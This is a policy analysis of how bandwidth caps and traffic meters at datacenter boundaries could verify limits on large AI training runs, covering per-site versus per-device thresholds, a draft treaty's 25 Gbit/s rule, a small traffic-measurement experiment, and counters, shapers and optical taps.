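### Thresholds per device and totals per site

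A link cap would have the same weakness if it restricted only transceivers above a certain speed. Under a limit of 500 Gbit/s per device, for example, a company could legally reach 10 Tbit/s with 25 modules of 400 Gbit/s. NVIDIA had to design a new product to get below 600 GB/s, but a datacenter operator could order slower modules that several manufacturers already sell. Lowering the limit to 300 Gbit/s would move buyers to 200 Gbit/s modules and raise their costs, but it would not limit total bandwidth.

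A sum at the site boundary removes the reason to do this. Three sites show the difference, with all rates in one direction:

| Connections leaving the site | Total | Limit of 500 Gbit/s per device | Limit of 1 Tbit/s per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 800 Gbit/s | 0.8 Tbit/s | Breaks it | Complies |
| Twenty-five of 400 Gbit/s | 10 Tbit/s | Complies | Breaks it |
| Fifty of 200 Gbit/s | 10 Tbit/s | Complies | Breaks it |

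The per-device limit permits the two sites that could easily train Llama synchronously with another site and forbids the third, which would have trouble doing so.

A company could also seek a larger total allowance by dividing a campus into several "sites", each with its own allowance. Every connection between the sites would then count against the allowance at both ends, and a training cluster needs those connections most. Ten sites with 1 Tbit/s each would be allowed 10 Tbit/s in total, but each would have only 1 Tbit/s for all its outside connections, including those to the rest of the cluster.

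The cap also wouldn't need the word "transitively". As long as it covers links to ordinary datacenters, the company would gain nothing by routing traffic through Ohio, just as with a limit on all the fiber pairs leaving a site.

The cluster rule used network speed to decide which computers to count together, and the draft treaty does the same with its threshold of 25 Gbit/s. Both leave companies free to install fast links. A regime that limits computing power needs to define which computers count together, whether or not it also caps the links. For separate sites, the definition would be better based on the total rate at which they can exchange data over all routes than on the speed of the fastest port. In the example of the fifty wavelengths, that rate is 10 Tbit/s whether the company buys fifty channels of 200 Gbit/s or twenty-five of 400 Gbit/s, and whether it routes them directly or through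 Ohio.

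## The 25 Gbit/s line in a draft treaty and a test of measured traffic

The draft treaty with the 25 Gbit/s threshold comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and supervises those above 10^22. Its members would have to find every large group of AI chips and bring it under monitoring in a declared facility within 120 days.

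A group counts as large if its chips together are more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to one group if they are in the same place, if the bandwidth between their machines adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to work together.

The drafters wanted a figure that ordinary people would never exceed by accident. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), they chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than almost any internet connection outside a datacenter but slower than the connections between AI machines. At that rate, one set of updates for Llama 3.1 405B takes more than four minutes to send, while the chips need 6.2 seconds to calculate a batch. In April 2026 MIRI added a limit on the chips' total memory, because a developer could still have trained a large model on many small groups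 of chips joined by slower connections.

Low-communication training makes this possible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test in which a newer version of DiLoCo, the best-known method, trained a model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Even four such links total at most 20 Gbit/s. The model matched one trained in a single datacenter on standard benchmarks, although it had only 12 billion parameters. The treaty would still prohibit an unregistered network like this because the groups work together, but inspectors would have to discover that they do.

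The draft treaty adds up the links, so a company can't avoid the threshold by using many slow ports, as it could under the American cluster rules. The wording doesn't specify whether to count one direction or both, or whether to add up the links between two locations or across the whole group. If the sum covers the whole group, thirty machines in separate homes, each with a 1 Gbit/s connection, exceed the 25 Gbit/s threshold, although no two of them can exchange data faster than 1 Gbit/s.

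The threshold makes almost no difference to links between large datacenters. Each site has far more than 16 chips in one place, so its owner has to declare the site whether or not it has a link, and the definition doesn't limit the link's speed. Another article would let the coalition's technical body restrict bandwidth and latency between chips, so that companies can run existing models but not train new ones, but it gives no figure for those restrictions.

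### An experiment with two machines

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested a restriction of this kind in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft treaty, supervised the project. They used two machines in Microsoft's cloud, each with two A100 chips, connected by a 100 Gbit/s link, and recorded how much data crossed the link during training and permitted use. For training, they fine-tuned two existing language models, one of them with 8 billion parameters. For permitted use, they had finished models generate text, images and short videos.

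| Work | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Writing text | About 10 kB/s |
| Generating images | Up to about 700 kB/s |
| Generating short videos | Below 1 MB/s |

Training moved at least 200,000 times as much data per second as writing text, and nearly 3,000 times as much as image generation did at its peak. Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a limit of 1 MB/s, or 8 Mbit/s, which lies between the rates for training and inference. At that limit, one set of updates for the 8-billion-parameter model, about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, would take almost four and a half hours to send. Low-communication training cut the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the monitor still flagged it.

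A limit on traffic needs a different number from a limit on equipment. The link could carry 100 Gbit/s, four times the draft treaty's threshold of 25 Gbit/s. But the training traffic averaged 16 to 24 Gbit/s, because the link was idle between exchanges. An inspector who compared average traffic with the threshold would not have flagged ordinary training.

The test was very small, with only four chips, and the experimenters chose the 1 MB/s limit partly by looking at graphs of the same runs, so it may fit other workloads less well. Their monitor, which they call "trivially spoofable" in this version, was software on the inspected machines, so the company being checked would control the readings.

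The experimenters didn't test reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Most of the computation goes into the attempts, which use the model much as answering a customer does, so the traffic may look more like permitted use. The experimenters also didn't test methods that exchange less data because they train only a small part of a model.

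### From two machines to a whole site

All of these measurements come from a link between machines, not between datacenters. The method also works between datacenters, because a meter can count bytes at the edge of a site just as it can at the back of a machine. But the 1 MB/s limit and the huge difference in traffic between training and permitted use don't apply there, because traffic from serving customers grows much faster with the number of chips than synchronization traffic does.

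Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that 256 chips writing text for customers send about 0.77 Gbit/s to the outside world. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips would send about 600 Gbit/s. Synchronous training of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 1,050 Gbit/s, less than twice as much. A site this large might finish each training batch sooner and so need a link perhaps ten times faster, but that would restore only a small part of the roughly 1,400-fold difference between the training traffic and the 256 chips' traffic.

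Most of the 600 Gbit/s is message overhead. Services that display an answer while the model is writing it send each token in a separate message, which Cankaya puts at about 250 bytes. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design for limiting traffic, uses an average of four bytes for the text of a token. At four bytes per token, the same answers come to about 10 Gbit/s. A regime could therefore widen the gap to roughly a hundredfold by requiring sites to bundle their output before it reaches the meter. The company operating a site could add the overhead back at a location closer to its customers.

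Adding up the limits for small groups of chips would give a site too high a limit. Lucid Computing would allow each rack of 72 chips 1 Gbit/s in each direction, averaged over 60 seconds. A site with 200,000 chips has about 2,800 such racks, so their allowances add up to 2.8 Tbit/s, which is more than enough to train Llama synchronously with another site.

### Counters, shapers and taps

A cap could also count measured traffic instead of fiber pairs, wavelengths, contracted capacity or transceiver line rate. It would then restrict what a company sends rather than what it can have or buy. The company could keep its spare fiber and fast transceivers, and upgrading equipment would not change what the limit allows. The limit would apply equally to owned and rented links. A regulator could revise it without making anyone replace equipment, as with the adjustable cap on total bandwidth between chips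 in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025).

The simplest meter is a counter that records how many bytes pass and when. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install simple monitoring software in a couple of person-weeks, without buying hardware. The readings would show how busy a site is, and perhaps something about the models it runs, but not what customers write. A counter also works on encrypted data. An inspector who can't rely on the company's software would need a separate device on the fibers at the site boundary, which costs more than the software and provides no additional information.

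A shaper counts traffic and holds it back when it exceeds the limit. Lucid Computing says its design needs only standard network equipment and no access to customers' data or the model. Two governments that distrust each other could each build a shaper and install them in series, so that all traffic passes through both. Lucid's full design also limits memory and sends customers' requests to racks at random. The company estimates that this full design would make training a model ten times the size of today's largest at least 350 times as expensive. The estimate deserves little weight, because an AI system produced it and nobody has tested the design.

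A tap copies the traffic, or a fingerprint of it, so that an inspector can later check what the traffic contained. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that sends inspectors only hashes, short codes that are computed from the data and change if the data changes. The company stores the data, and inspectors can later choose hashes at random and have a secure facility examine the data behind them. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 such checks have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

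Trust is the hard part of this design, because the company fears the device will leak its secrets and the inspector fears the company has tampered with it. Cankaya and colleagues use optical splitters, which divert a little of the light in a fiber, so that each side can watch what the other's equipment sends. The company can recompute every hash and confirm that nothing else reaches the inspector. Neither side has to trust a processor the other made. The parts exist, and Cankaya notes that the German stock exchange already records trading traffic with similar devices, but nobody has yet demonstrated the complete design in hardware.

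A tap, unlike a counter, could help an inspector find out whether 5 TB that left a site was a backup or a set of model updates. But the company has to store everything it sends and let the secure facility read some of it. A company might also hide data inside a model's ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 Mbit/s this way. A counter can't detect hidden data either, but its total includes those bits.

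Taps at the site boundary are cheap if little data crosses it. Cankaya estimates that the materials to tap 60 Tbit/s would cost $885,000, or about 0.01 percent of the cost of xAI's first Colossus datacenter. That capacity is a hundred times the text traffic of a 200,000-chip site, which leaves plenty of room for other uses. But each site in Epoch AI's imagined network could send 12 Pbit/s over its two links. At the same price per bit, tapping only the outgoing traffic would cost about $177 million, or 1.7 percent of the cost of an average site. Taps inside the datacenter are also more expensive. Cankaya estimates that taps on the optical links between chips would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent as much as the site, and they would only sample the traffic. But they would reveal more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that taps farther from the chips are easier to install but may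 be less useful to an inspector.

None of these devices can measure a fiber that bypasses it. Inspectors would still have to trace every cable across the site boundary and make sure that no wireless link replaces one. The draft treaty cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent. Under that treaty, inspectors at the gates of former missile plants could weigh or sometimes x-ray large vehicles as they left, but couldn't enter the plants. Scher and colleagues think similar readings at the edge of a datacenter would provide some clues, but they expect that reasonable assurance would also require a combination of other measures, such as cameras, inspectors on site and controls on the chips.

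### Peak rate or total volume

A traffic limit could apply to the highest rate at any moment or to the total over a longer period, such as a day. The difference matters most for copies of a finished model, which a company may need to send to another site so that customers there can use it. Such a copy is as large as a set of updates, but the company sends it far less often. These are the figures for one direction, using Llama 3.1 405B and a site with 200,000 chips:

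| Traffic leaving the site | Volume per day | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the model | 0.81 TB | 0.075 Gbit/s |
| Low-communication training | 1.1 TB | 0.1 Gbit/s |
| Text for customers, bundled | 100 TB | 10 Gbit/s |
| Text for customers, with packaging | 6,500 TB | 600 Gbit/s |
| Synchronous training | 11,300 TB | 1,050 Gbit/s |

A daily limit of 200 TB would allow the bundled text and more than 100 copies of the model, but less than 2 percent of the synchronization traffic. The company could send each copy at the link's full speed. Under a peak limit of 20 Gbit/s, which permits about the same volume over a day, each copy would take more than five minutes even if nothing else used the link. That is tolerable for one copy, but the daily limit would suit a company with much larger models or urgent backups better.

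Volume is also easier to measure. The monitor in the two-machine experiment took a reading every 15 seconds, so an alert based on the rate at that moment could miss a short burst between readings, which a running total would include. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore added an alert for more than 2 GB in an hour. That averages about 0.56 MB/s, so for steady traffic it is stricter than their 1 MB/s limit.

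The drawback of a long period is that a company can use its whole allowance in a few minutes. With a daily allowance of 200 TB, it could exchange about 250 sets of Llama updates at full speed, which is less than half an hour of synchronous training and too little to advance a large training run much. But if the allowance covered a month, the company could train for most of a day without a break. A drafter should therefore use a short period and make exceptions for large copies. For example, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading a model first onto a server that the inspector trusts, where someone can check it before it goes on to the cluster.

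No daily limit can separate low-communication training from sending copies of the model, because on Scher and Thiergart's rough figures, the sites would exchange only slightly more data in a day than one copy contains. A peak limit doesn't solve this either. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, explains that the original DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not the peak, because the groups still exchange the whole model at once. A later version spreads the exchange over time and reduces both.

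The direction of the traffic is a better clue, since copying a model sends data one way, while synchronization sends similar amounts both ways. But reinforcement learning could send most of its data one way too, if one site generated the attempts while another trained the model and regularly sent back new copies. Backups, video and other cloud traffic could also hide a small exchange. The draft treaty would help a little, because it encourages governments to keep AI chips out of buildings full of other computers, so a meter would record less unrelated traffic.

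Some researchers doubt that any of this would stop a capable developer. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that bandwidth caps on AI sites and monitoring of internet traffic are both likely to be ineffective, and favors tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers and limiting memory. *The Closing Window* (2026) says internet providers might be able to look for suspicious transfers, but warns that competent adversaries might defeat this. Both papers mainly concern developers who hide their chips. A declared site with a meter on every fiber is easier to watch, and the table suggests that the meters could reliably catch synchronous training. For low-communication training, they could at best give inspectors a reason to ask questions.

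A traffic limit also leaves the fast link in place. A company with a 10 Pbit/s connection could comply for years, then disconnect the meter and train at full speed the same day. The regulator would know within minutes, because the readings would stop. Under a limit on fiber pairs, the company would first have to obtain and equip many more of them.
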